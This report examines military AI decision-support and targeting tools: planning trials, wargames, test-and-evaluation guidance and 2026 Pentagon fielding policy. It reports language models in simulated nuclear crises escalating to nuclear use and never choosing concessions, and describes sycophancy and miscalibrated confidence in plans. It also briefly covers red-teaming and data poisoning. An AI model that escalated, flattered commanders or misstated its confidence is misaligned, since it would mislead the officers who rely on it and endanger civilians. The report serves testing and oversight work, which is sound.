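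It is unclear what these percentages mean. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) says only that the Air Force evaluated the plans. Neither account names the graders, says whether they knew which plans came from software, or defines "viable". The definition matters because a grader who checked only fuel and range would pass a plan to bomb an empty building. The accounts also don't say which tools used language models, although Henley's discussion of their risks suggests that some did.

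The human figure is a weak baseline for how a trained staff would do on familiar work, though it may be a fair picture of the first hours of a crisis. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately put people under stress and outside their normal training, and given them about 20 pages of new material to absorb. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People also forgot details, while the best tools kept everything.

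The company with the best tool had also reformatted all the spreadsheets and rewritten the narrative documents so that its software could read them. In a war, someone would have to do this continually as reports arrived. The simulation did not fully include weather, so people added its effects by hand. Weather had caused the error that the general described after the second trial. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

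Even if 97 per cent of a tool's plans were workable, people would still need to check them, because a list of ten would contain at least one unworkable plan about a quarter of the time, assuming errors were independent. The published figures also cover only the plans the software proposed, not the plans people chose after working with it.

Later trials have been more complicated. In May 2026 the Air Force linked three AI functions from different companies: one identified objects, another matched them with available forces and a third wrote courses of action. A captain said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that the team could now complete five or six tasks in the time one used to take, but the analysis was still under way. If each function were right 95 per cent of the time and no later step caught an earlier mistake, about 86 per cent of the final plans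 would be free of errors. During another trial, in July, the rules of engagement changed. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes software that measured the process in real time, but does not report what share of the plans were viable.

### Models in simulated crises

DASH used tactical problems with fairly clear limits. Other researchers have used simulated crises to study what kinds of action language models favour when an opponent can respond. In these studies, the models usually act as national leaders rather than as advisers to them.

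Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. According to the summary in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. The models tested in both studies are now out of date. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tested later models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1) for legal risk, moral harm and regional bias. It argues that faults in these commercial models could plausibly survive retraining for military use, because entrenched biases are hard to remove.

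Payne, of King's College London, had newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play 21 games as leaders of two rival nuclear powers loosely based on those of the Cold War. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move with a stated level of confidence, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ to allow bluffing. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw the options described in words, without numbers. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to represent an accident, and notified only the side whose action it had replaced.

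Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides of a game against itself. Converted from Payne's percentages, the results were as follows.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 |

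Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened because the simulated accident mechanism escalated an already extreme choice, while Gemini's was deliberate. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position.

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most between scenarios. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight of its appearances with a deadline. Payne points out that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios could explain some of the difference. But military plans nearly always have a deadline, and a test that used only scenarios without deadlines would have made GPT-5.2 look cautious.

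These rates are not reliable forecasts of real advice. Every game had a winner, no one died, and the instructions described one of the two countries' leaders as tolerant of risk. A model asked to play such a leader may escalate because the role calls for it. No people played the same games, so the rates cannot be compared directly with human ones. All three models now have successors, which may behave differently. *MA-Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark published in October, tests operational planning, which is closer to staff work than playing a president is.

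For decision support, the unused concessions may matter more than the nuclear strikes. A commander would probably notice a tool proposing a nuclear attack, but would find it much harder to notice that none of ten proposals involves waiting, pulling back or opening talks.

### Four faults in a written plan

Language models sometimes hallucinate, or invent facts. A plan for a river crossing might rely on a ford that is too deep for tanks, or on an engineer company that the brigade does not have. Even a low error rate for single facts can leave errors in many plans. If each plan contains 40 factual claims, and each claim is right 99 per cent of the time, about one plan in three will contain at least one factual error.

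Organisers saw no hallucinations in the third DASH trial. The tools worked from a clearly defined set of documents, a well-known way to reduce hallucination, but Ohlund warned that unfamiliar military jargon and acronyms remained a risk. HalluLens, a 2025 hallucination benchmark, tested models of that period, so its figures cannot be used as an error rate for a current planning tool. The mistake with the infrared weapon was different because the software left out a relevant fact, though The War Zone's headline calls such errors hallucinations. Checking every statement in the plan against a database would not have found the omission.

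A second fault is sycophancy, the tendency to give users the answer they seem to want. Developers train models partly on people's ratings, and people often prefer agreement. Suppose the brigade commander types, "The bridge looks like our best chance. Give me options." The model may rank the bridge first and raise its estimated chance of success from 60 to 80 per cent, although nothing about the enemy has changed. This is hard to test for because a planning tool is supposed to follow the commander's intent, including the deadline and the acceptable losses, without letting the commander's hopes affect its estimate of whether the rockets will hit.

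Wording can also change a plan when the facts are the same. One intelligence report might say that the battery "has withdrawn into the town", and another that it "has taken up positions in the town". Both describe the same launchers at the same coordinates, but the first suggests a retreating enemy and may lead the model to recommend an immediate attack. Lamparth and colleagues' finding about framing is a reason to test for this effect. Testers could have officers write each report in several ways and count how often the top plan changes. They would also need to grade the alternatives, because some variation is harmless if the plans are equally good.

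Finally, a model's stated confidence may not match its accuracy. In one of Payne's games, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might conceal a real move to a strategic strike, but predicted that GPT-5.2 would only make a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, which the accident mechanism turned into all-out war. In another game, Claude wrote that it might be underweighting the risks of escalation, and in the same turn threatened a strategic nuclear strike. The mention of uncertainty in a plan is therefore no evidence that the plan allows for it.

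In the river crossing, the officer might see "80 per cent" beside a paragraph of sensible warnings and assume that the figure already takes them into account. Testers can measure calibration on forecasts that come true or fail within hours, such as whether a convoy will reach a junction by noon. Good calibration on these forecasts would not show that a model's estimate of an 80 per cent chance of winning a battle is meaningful.

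### The case for more options

People under pressure often consider only a few familiar plans. An Air Force sergeant in the second DASH trial told DefenseScoop that he would automatically think of using a reconnaissance aircraft to inspect an unknown object, but that a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. The software could suggest the satellite because its list included the forces of every service. In the river crossing, a staff that had thought only of the bridge might learn about the ford, and the brigade might not need to fire rockets into a town.

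Speed has a similar benefit when the situation changes. If families start to shelter near the battery at 4 a.m., a staff that needs an hour to write a new plan may go ahead with the old one. A tool that drafts alternatives in a minute leaves most of that hour for checking them, though commanders might not use the time that way.

The time saved over a whole planning process is smaller than the trials might suggest. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out. If the steps took equal time, eliminating this one would save about 8 per cent. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an advertisement, claims that planning time fell by 36 per cent and cites a project at two American regional commands. This is a vendor's figure, but it is more believable for a full process than a 400-fold gain.

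One proposal is to have language models only generate options, while people estimate the chances of success, rank the plans and choose. This would keep most of these benefits, and it fits Probasco and colleagues' advice to limit these models to a defined set of tasks that testers have validated. The model's mistakes would also be confined to the options, where people have the best chance of catching them. An unworkable option does no harm if someone rejects it, and a good one is useful even if the model cannot estimate its chances of success.

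People can compare five options but not 300, so someone or something still has to shorten the list. The Air Force is considering a larger role for software in this step. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, Ohlund describes an arrangement in which the computer makes and ranks all the recommendations, while people make some final decisions. As a middle course, conventional software could remove plans that break fixed limits on range, fuel or protected sites, and people could rank a varied sample of the rest.

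Users would probably soon break a written rule against asking the model which plan is best. Probasco and colleagues warn that users will apply a general-purpose tool to tasks it was not tested for. An officer with ten plans and five minutes to choose one will ask the model which is best and get an answer. The restriction would have to be built into the software.

### Testing a tool that offers targets "within seconds"

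*Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, June 2026) describes a tool built with AI agents, which are programs that can carry out several steps by themselves, such as searching databases and comparing the results. Tucker noted continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents. The "within seconds" in the title refers to how soon the options appear. Before using such a tool, a commander would need to know how long it takes to reach an option that someone has checked, and how often that option is wrong.

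Testers could build a set of scenarios from past exercises and have officers from outside the programme grade the options without knowing whether a person or the tool wrote them. The graders would need a written standard for judging separately whether the target is what the record says, whether the force can carry out the strike, whether the estimate of civilian harm uses current information, and whether a better option is missing. At least two officers should grade each option. If they often disagree, a single figure such as 97 per cent would hide their disagreement about what makes a good plan.

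Some test scenarios should have no acceptable new target, because a tool that always returns five options would still return five, and a hurried staff might strike the least bad one. Other scenarios should repeat the same facts with different wording, a different deadline or a hint about what the commander prefers. Testers could also put an out-of-date record in the database, as with the school in Minab, and see whether the agents find the conflict with newer sources or repeat the old label.

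Testers need the largest samples for the most serious errors. If they examine 300 options and find no proposal to strike a protected site, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it is below 1 in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 options with no such error. At ten minutes each, grading these would take 500 hours, or 50 hours for each of ten officers. That is a reasonable amount of work for a system that might propose thousands of targets in a war. The options would have to come from many different scenarios, because 3,000 variations on one river crossing would mostly test the same thing.

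A test of the complete system would give the same problems to comparable staffs, some with the tool and some without it. As in the exercise suggested for Maven, testers would plant errors and count how many each staff caught. They would also record how many good options each staff rejected and how long it took to reach a final decision. They would have to repeat at least the main parts of the test whenever the developer changed the model, which could happen often under the American order to field new models within 30 days.

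## The Pentagon's 2025 guide to testing AI and what a test can show

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises government test teams on systems that contain AI. The Pentagon office responsible for developmental testing published it in February, and a companion volume, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), followed in September. A separate rulebook, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), covers operational testing.

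The February guidebook starts from the position that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Engineers can test an aircraft at two speeds and infer how it will behave in between, because they know from physics where behaviour changes abruptly, such as near the speed of sound. Machine learning has no comparable theory. An image model might recognise a rocket launcher at noon and at four o'clock but miss it at two because of a shadow. The Department of Defense therefore wants testers to look for a system's worst behaviour as well as measure its average. The guidebook leaves most of the testing of language models to a later edition, so its advice suits software that identifies trucks better than software that plans river crossings.

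### What is binding

According to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, instructions and manuals set out what American military programmes must do, and guidebooks explain how to do it. A programme manager could therefore ignore much of the guidebook without breaking a rule.

The binding duties come from other documents that the guidebook cites. Under Instruction 5000.61, teams must verify and validate a model and its data throughout their lives, and an authorised official must accredit both for a specific use. An official who accredited the launcher model for desert surveillance, for example, would have to decide again before a force used it over forest. The department's ethical principles for AI also require well-defined uses, testing throughout a system's life and a way to switch off a system that does not behave as intended.

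Some of these duties existed before there was an agreed way to perform them. As of February 2025, the armed services had published no procedures for validating machine-learning models, and there was no official guidance on validating the models' training data. The Department of Defense also acknowledges that it has no well-established measures for its ethical principles. In March 2025, *Safe and Effective*, a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommended that policy offices and engineers develop such measures together.

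The guidebook is unclear about which programmes need the reviews in Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomy in weapons. One passage links these reviews, held before development and again before fielding, to autonomous weapons, while another calls them mandatory for all programmes that use AI. The directive does not cover software that recommends targets, so a team testing such software should not rely on the reviews to catch problems that its own tests miss.

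Most of the rest is advice. The guidebook lists many questions in four steps, which cover the data, the model, the complete system and the system after fielding, but the Department of Defense notes that not every programme will need to answer all of them.

### From the conditions of use to the fielded system

Testers need a concept of employment, which describes how a force will use the system for a particular task. For the launcher software, it would say which drones supply the images, over what terrain and in what weather, who reads the results and how quickly they must act. Without it, testers cannot tell whether their data match the intended use. The Department of Defense says good measures of this match are generally lacking, so experts have to judge it. Data that mirror everyday conditions may be the wrong choice when a mission depends on rare events. A test set of 3,000 ordinary trucks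 might not include a single ambulance, although mistaking an ambulance for a launcher would be one of the worst errors the software could make.

*Keeping test data separate.* Developers commonly set aside 10 to 30 per cent of their data for testing and do not use it to train or adjust the model. The Department of Defense says they can divide this share again so that outside testers have their own set. Test images can still be nearly the same as training images, even if no image appears in both sets. Drone video contains many nearly identical frames, so if a developer shuffles the frames before setting some aside, the model may be tested on a picture of a truck after training on one taken a fraction of a second earlier. Setting aside all the footage from certain flights or districts would prevent this.

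Testers may also have no right to see the training data. American procurement rules presume that the government will generally not pay for a contractor's data, and the usual contract wording on "data" may not cover training data. The Department of Defense advises testers to explain the value of this access early, so that officials can negotiate for it. CNAS wants contracts to require developers to disclose which parts of a system use AI, because testers and users may otherwise not know.

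Accuracy, the share of all outputs that are right, can be misleading when targets are rare. In the district with 10,000 trucks, 100 of them launchers, the software that marked 90 launchers and 99 other trucks was right about 98.9 per cent of the trucks. Software that never marked anything would be right about 99 per cent. Testers therefore also measure precision, the share of marked trucks that are launchers (48 per cent here), and recall, the share of launchers that the software marks (90 per cent).

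Developers often combine the two in a single number called the F1 score, but this hides a choice that commanders should make. The software above and a more cautious model that marks 48 launchers and only six other trucks both have an F1 score of 0.62. The first finds nearly twice as many launchers but also puts far more innocent drivers on the list. The Department of Defense says testers should check that the measure used in training reflects what users value, and warns that the wrong measure can do more harm than having no measure.

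Forecasts of civilian harm have a similar problem. If a forecast is off by one person on 99 strikes and by 101 on the hundredth, the average error is only two. Machine-learning models are prone to occasional extreme errors, so testers would need to report the largest errors alongside the average. Requirements such as "detects targets as well as humans" also need to specify whether the standard is the best analyst, an average analyst or an average analyst who is tired after a night shift.

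An enemy can fool software in use by changing what its sensors detect, or corrupt its training data beforehand (data poisoning). The Department of Defense recommends testing for deception with searches in which the result of each trial guides the next. A tester might drape a net over a launcher, see the model's confidence score fall from 90 to 70, and keep moving the net until the model no longer marks the vehicle. A random sample of launchers might never include that arrangement of the net. Automated tools can run these searches, but they need an accredited simulation.

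Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI*, extends the idea to planning software. Specialised teams would try to trick the software into recommending strikes that break the law of war, and operators would receive a list of the weaknesses the teams found. Callahan works for Scale AI, which builds such evaluations and would benefit from more of them, but the list would be useful whoever compiled it. The guidebook leaves cyberattacks on AI to later guidance. By March 2026 the Pentagon had issued a new manual on cyber developmental testing (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*).

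*Testing with users.* The guidebook draws on a Pentagon framework with 13 topics, including workload, training and trust. Testers should assess training with ordinary personnel, not engineers, contractors or hand-picked "golden" crews. They should measure whether people understand the display when their workload suddenly rises, and compare users' trust with the system's performance. The Department of Defense adds that a good result is not enough if it was reached for bad reasons. An officer who rejects a false target because the image is too dark is right, but would also have rejected a real launcher in the same light.

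*Monitoring after fielding.* Performance can drift as the world changes or the enemy adapts. To detect this, testers can compare recent inputs with the data used to build and test the model. They can do this without knowing which outputs were right, so the comparison can give an early warning, but it cannot show how many more errors the software is making. The Department of Defense recommends setting thresholds that trigger intervention, and keeping the test teams and equipment that a programme would normally give up after fielding.

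### The complaint of 2023

Two years earlier, the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), part of a review for the Department of the Air Force, found no standard, repeatable process for testing and sustaining AI. The Air Force had long required new aircraft to pass developmental testing before operational testing, and sent them back if they failed the latter. This order does not suit a model that changes every few weeks. In the few cases the committee knew of, including Project Maven, the Air Force had added AI to systems already in service, outside the normal process for major programmes. One speaker told the committee, "We are not classically trained to do this".

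The guidebook supplies much of the missing method. Like the National Academies and CNAS, the Pentagon now wants testing to begin early and continue throughout a system's life. The practical obstacles are harder to remove through guidance. The National Academies pointed out that aircraft would have to record sensor data in a usable form and send it back for retraining, over connections that a force may not have in wartime. CNAS asks for shared, validated simulation tools so that each programme need not build its own. These measures need money and staff, but the Pentagon has since cut its operational testing office and made it easier to waive requirements.

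### How much a clean test proves

Suppose the software makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5 per cent. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a bound of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

This explains the sample sizes given earlier for planning tools. 300 trials without an error put the error rate below about 1 per cent, and about 3,000 put it below 0.1 per cent. If a force nominates 1,000 targets a day, roughly the American pace on the first day of the war with Iran, an error rate of 1 per cent means ten wrong nominations a day. A rate of 0.1 per cent means one a day, or 38 over 38 days at that pace.

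If the system makes one mistake, the upper bound on its error rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, so testers need about 470 trials to show that the rate is below 1 per cent. Even good systems often fail a test that allows no mistakes. Software with a true error rate of 0.1 per cent, a tenth of that limit, would fail a 300-trial test about a quarter of the time.

Developers will reasonably want to fix the fault and try again, but repeated attempts make a pass weaker evidence. Software with a true error rate of 1 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 trials without an error. If a company submits 14 versions with that error rate, there is about an even chance that at least one will pass. Testers should report the failed attempts and use new cases each time, because the developer may have adjusted the software to the old ones.

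The trials must also be independent. If 300 photographs show 30 sites from ten angles each, and the software's answer for a site is either right from all ten angles or wrong from all ten, testers have only 30 independent trials. The upper bound is then about 10 per cent.

### Checking stated confidence

The guidebook's advice on calibration is mainly that users' trust should match the system's performance. Users can hardly judge how much to trust a system if the confidence scores on their screens are misleading. To check the scores, testers group outputs by stated confidence and count how many in each group were right. In this invented example, they check 1,000 outputs.

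| Average stated confidence | Outputs checked | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 per cent | 200 | 104 | 52 per cent |
| 65 per cent | 200 | 122 | 61 per cent |
| 75 per cent | 200 | 134 | 67 per cent |
| 85 per cent | 200 | 142 | 71 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 200 | 156 | 78 per cent |

With 200 outputs in each group, the sampling error is about six or seven percentage points either way, so the gaps between stated confidence and results in the first two rows could be due to chance. The gaps in the last two rows are too large for that. The software is most overconfident about the outputs officers are most likely to trust, and those marked 95 per cent are wrong more than one time in five. The average gap is about nine points.

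Developers can often correct this by changing the display to show 71 where it used to show 85, but they would need to check the correction on new data. Testers should also look at outputs below the cut-off for nominating a target, because commanders may later lower the cut-off and rely on scores that nobody had checked.

Good calibration overall can hide bad calibration in particular conditions. Suppose the software gives 100 vehicles seen by day and another 100 seen by night an 85 per cent chance of being launchers. If 95 of the first group and 75 of the second are launchers, then 85 per cent of all 200 are launchers, but the score was too low by day and too high by night. Even perfectly calibrated software may not be useful. If 1 per cent of trucks carry launchers, a program that gives every truck a 1 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone tell which trucks carry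 them.

### When the trials do not resemble the war

All these calculations assume that the trials resemble the system's actual use. For instance, the manual check that found Lavender's list 90 per cent accurate was weak evidence of the list's accuracy after officers changed the threshold.

An overall error rate is an average across conditions. Suppose software misidentifies 1 per cent of vehicles in clear air and 10 per cent in smoke. If 5 per cent of test images contain smoke, the measured error rate is about 1.5 per cent. In a battle where 40 per cent of images contain smoke, the same software would have an error rate of 4.6 per cent. Testers who measure each condition separately can calculate the error rate for a new mix of those conditions, but not for a mix that includes a condition they never tested.

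Combat data are scarce, particularly for the events that matter most. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) notes that the military may hold sensitive data that would improve a model but be unable to share them with the company that builds it. The paper proposes combining evidence from simple simulations, more realistic ones and live trials. This would help testers cover more situations, provided the simulations contain the features the model relies on. The Department of Defense warns that a model may respond to details that people consider irrelevant. For example, a simulated truck could look perfect to an analyst but lack a pattern of noise in real drone video that affects the model's output.

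A random sample measures how often the software fails by chance, but an enemy who adapts will look for failures deliberately. Suppose only one camouflage pattern in 100 hides a launcher from the software. A test with randomly chosen patterns would put the miss rate at about 1 per cent. An enemy who discovered the right pattern and painted it on every launcher could make the software miss all of them. Testers can search for such a pattern first, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists. The 3/*n* rule does not limit how often the software might fail when an enemy chooses the cases.

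### Testing the reviewer and the software together

A developer may also ask testers to measure the software's errors, while assuming that people will catch most of them. In an invented example, a system makes 1,000 nominations a day, and 50 of them (5 per cent) are wrong. If reviewers catch nine in ten of these errors, five wrong targets get through each day. If they are rushed and catch only two in ten, 40 get through. A test of the software alone would not show this difference, because the software's error rate is the same in both cases.

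Measuring how well reviewers catch errors takes far fewer cases than proving that software rarely makes them. If testers plant 50 wrong targets in an exercise and the reviewers catch 45, their true detection rate is probably between 79 and 96 per cent. If they catch ten, it is probably between 11 and 33 per cent. That is precise enough to distinguish careful review from hurried review, and testers could repeat the exercise at several speeds to find where detection drops sharply.

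The planted errors have to resemble the software's own mistakes. A target in the middle of a lake is easy to reject, but a lorry carrying pipes may fool the reviewer for the same reason that it fooled the model. Reviewers will also be more alert if a fifth of the list is wrong than if one target in 100 is, so part of the exercise should use long lists with few errors. Testers also need to count the correct targets that reviewers reject, because a team that rejected everything would catch every error but make the software useless.

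An experiment by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, shows that people can also change a system's results by refusing to use it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* recounts how the agency's dogfighting program easily beat a human pilot in simulation. In a real aircraft, with a test pilot on board to take over if necessary, it no longer performed as it had in simulation. Josh Wallin, who wrote the CNAS report, explained that the unusual manoeuvres that had excited the developers were often why test pilots switched the program off. DARPA was testing an autonomous aircraft rather than decision support, but officers could likewise reject a targeting tool's best suggestions because they look strange. Wallin concludes that developers should bring in operators well before operational testing.

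### Fielding in stages

Testers largely agree with the objection that no test will anticipate a real war. The National Academies called it certain that models would meet conditions missing from their training data. But a test can rule out a bad system even if it cannot guarantee a good one, because software that confuses trucks with launchers in good light and without an enemy will hardly do better under fire. Testing therefore has some value whether one concludes from its limits that armed forces should not use such software to choose targets or that they should field it quickly and learn from combat.

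The usual reply is to field the system in stages and keep testing. The Department of Defense suggests a limited rollout or trials with selected users. For the launcher software, a force could first run it in the background while analysts worked as before, then compare its list with theirs. Nobody would strike on the software's advice at this stage. The force could then give it to one unit, for one type of target, with a daily limit on nominations. Commanders would extend its use only if the error rate stayed below a threshold they had set in advance.

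Monitoring takes time to reveal a problem. Suppose analysts check 50 randomly chosen nominations a day, and the error rate rises from 1 to 3 per cent. Over ten days they would expect to find 15 errors instead of five. An alarm set at ten errors in ten days would detect such a rise about nine times in ten, and would seldom go off if the rate hadn't risen. But at 1,000 nominations a day, the software could produce about 200 extra wrong nominations in those ten days. A daily limit of 100 would reduce this to about 20, which is a strong argument for starting with a low limit.

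The alarm also depends on analysts finding out which nominations were wrong. If a nominated truck later fires a rocket, they know the nomination was right, but if it drives away, they may not be able to tell. After a strike, the evidence may be under rubble. The force would have to use drones to check nominations it had not struck, when commanders wanted the same drones to find new targets.

Each new version of a model needs another test. The Department of Defense warns that every retraining changes a model's performance, generally by an unpredictable amount. Developers can quickly rerun tests on stored images, but reviewers may need new exercises if the new version makes different kinds of mistakes.

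Shanahan, the former head of Project Maven, expects updates in "hours and days, not months and years", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Software that a force does not update during a war will become outdated, and the enemy will learn to defeat it. Shanahan suggests that specially qualified people could test updates within combat units, because sending everything to a central facility would take too long. A unit might test 100 cases in an afternoon. If the software got every case right, the test would show only that its error rate was below 3 per cent. A test of that size could catch a badly broken update, but it could not show that a new version was slightly better than the old one. The unit should therefore be able to go back to the previous version, as CNAS (2024) recommends. The tester would also need some independence from a commander who was waiting for targets.

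Staged fielding is least useful when a war starts at full intensity. A force can run the software in the background for years of peacetime surveillance, but an opening day with 1,000 targets rules out a small first stage in combat. For that situation, the guidebook describes a monitor that checks whether an input is unlike anything in the training data and, if so, passes the case to a less capable but more dependable method, which in targeting could be an analyst. Testers would have to show that the monitor detects unfamiliar cases, and commanders would have to keep enough analysts to handle them.

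## The American order to field new models within 30 days

Fielding a system in stages takes time, but in January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to get the newest AI models to the armed forces within 30 days of their public release. He has also given officials the power to waive many of the department's testing rules. Congress has ordered an assessment of major AI systems, but the Pentagon has until 2028 to complete it. The department has also shut out Anthropic, the maker of Claude, after the company refused to allow two uses of its model.

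### The January strategy

On 9 January, Hegseth issued the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, which uses the administration's new name for the Department of Defense. The strategy requires the department's chief digital and AI officer to agree a schedule with suppliers so that the armed forces can deploy the latest models "within 30 days of public release" (Department of War, 2026). Meeting this schedule becomes a primary criterion for buying models in future.

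The order requires quick deployment to be possible. It does not oblige every unit to adopt each new model, and it does not specify how much of the 30 days should go on testing. The same deadline applies whatever the model is used for. One of the strategy's seven leading projects, GenAI.mil, offers commercial models to three million personnel, many of whom will presumably use them for office work. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

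Officials must report monthly on how quickly the leading projects deploy their systems. They must also measure how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect missions, and future funding will largely depend on these measures. The Department of War does not ask for an error rate, although a measure of "mission impact" could include one. Usage is a poor substitute for an error rate, because officers who approve every recommendation without checking it also use the tool heavily.

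A month is long enough for some useful tests. Grading 3,000 proposed options, as in the earlier example of a planning tool, would take ten officers 50 hours each. But the scenarios, the graders and the results from staffs working without the tool would all have to be ready on the day the model came out. A test team that only started writing scenarios then could easily use up the month before testing anything.

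The Pentagon has often moved more slowly than planned in the strategy. Kane and Chaudhry note that it missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of the leading projects and has not reported on their progress. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil only on 31 August, after a long wait.

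### What officials can waive

The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board that can "waive non-statutory requirements". The board meets monthly under Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief. The Department of War lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to remove, along with rules on data sharing, security approvals, contracting and hiring. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks".

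A non-statutory requirement is one that the department or another part of the executive branch, rather than Congress, created. The board's power therefore depends on whether Congress wrote the requirement into law.

| Requirement | Who made it | Can the board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Validating and accrediting models and their data (Instruction 5000.61) | Pentagon | Yes |
| Detailed procedures for operational testing (Manual 5000.101) | Pentagon | Yes, unless they repeat a duty in law |
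| Testing under National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 | President | Presumably not, because the Pentagon answers to the president |
| Operational testing of major weapons programmes before full production | Congress | No |
| Assessing major AI systems (section 1533 of the 2026 defence act) | Congress | No |

The law on weapons programmes gives little protection here, because it was designed for large purchases such as aircraft, and a new language model inside existing planning software may not count as one. The board can therefore waive most of the detailed testing rules for decision-support systems. It has no power over the law of war, which limits what a commander may do with a system's recommendations, however little testing the system has had.

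The board may not have used this power to waive tests for any targeting system. But the strategy does not require the board to publish its waivers, so outsiders might never learn of one.

### Memorandum 11

President Donald Trump signed a second document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on 5 June. It covers the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon and has four pillars: adoption, adaptation of commercial technology, assurance and accountability. The adoption pillar requires agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay". Kane and Chaudhry write that the memorandum requires deployment within a month, but the 30-day figure appears only in the January strategy.

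Assurance means that systems must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The White House defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including some for which the system was not intended. Read literally, this standard is demanding because systems must cope with distribution shift. The memorandum also requires "rigorous" measures, including testing, but sets no error rate or minimum amount of evidence. Much of the assurance pillar instead addresses the risk that a supplier or an enemy could disable or alter a system that troops depend on. Agencies must use contracts or other means to prevent this.

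Kane and Chaudhry are partly right to complain that Trump named no office to take charge of assurance and directed no money to it. The memorandum gives the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence 120 days, or until 3 October, to submit standard testing methods for review, with the Pentagon acting through the director of the National Security Agency. It also calls for an AI test range if Congress provides the money. But it does not say who will test each new model or who can stop a model that fails from being fielded. It separately orders an update of Directive 3000.09.

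### A smaller testing office and a later assessment

The Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, runs an office that Congress created in 1983 to oversee the armed services' tests and report on them independently. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office's staff cut by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive. He called some of its work redundant and not required by law. The department expected the cut to save more than $300 million a year.

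The services' own test organisations still carry out operational testing, but after the cut fewer people outside a service can question its results. If each review takes as long as before, an office with half the staff can examine half as many systems, just as the strategy calls for more frequent updates.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), part of the annual defence act that became law on 18 December 2025, requires the Pentagon to form a team and write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures and time periods for validating models, and the team must match the level of assessment to the risk of each use. Congress also wanted the framework to help the Pentagon develop or buy models rapidly, so it treated testing and speed as compatible.

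The Pentagon had to set up the team by 1 June 2026 and brief Congress within 30 days of doing so, but it did not have to tell the public. As of December 2026, the framework is due in six months, and the Pentagon has until 1 January 2028 to finish assessing its major systems. If one supplier released a new model every three months and the Pentagon fielded each within 30 days, about eight would enter service between the January 2026 strategy and the assessment deadline.

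In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) criticise the law for leaving terms such as "governance structures" undefined and for setting no performance thresholds, though they accept that fixed thresholds could quickly go out of date. They also see a gap in its coverage, because a "major" system must have at least 500 users a year and some of the most powerful systems may have far fewer. A targeting tool used by ten 20-person teams, the size of the 18th Airborne Corps team that used Maven, would have 200 users and fall outside the requirement.

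Testing capacity may increase if a House Armed Services Committee proposal for the 2027 defence act becomes law. The proposal would authorise regional centres for testing weapons and new technology.

### The argument for speed

Supporters of rapid fielding make four main claims: rivals are already fielding military AI, delay leads to deaths and lost advantage, use reveals faults that tests miss, and the old testing rules were written for hardware. In GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, Michael puts the conclusion as "speed defines victory in the AI era".

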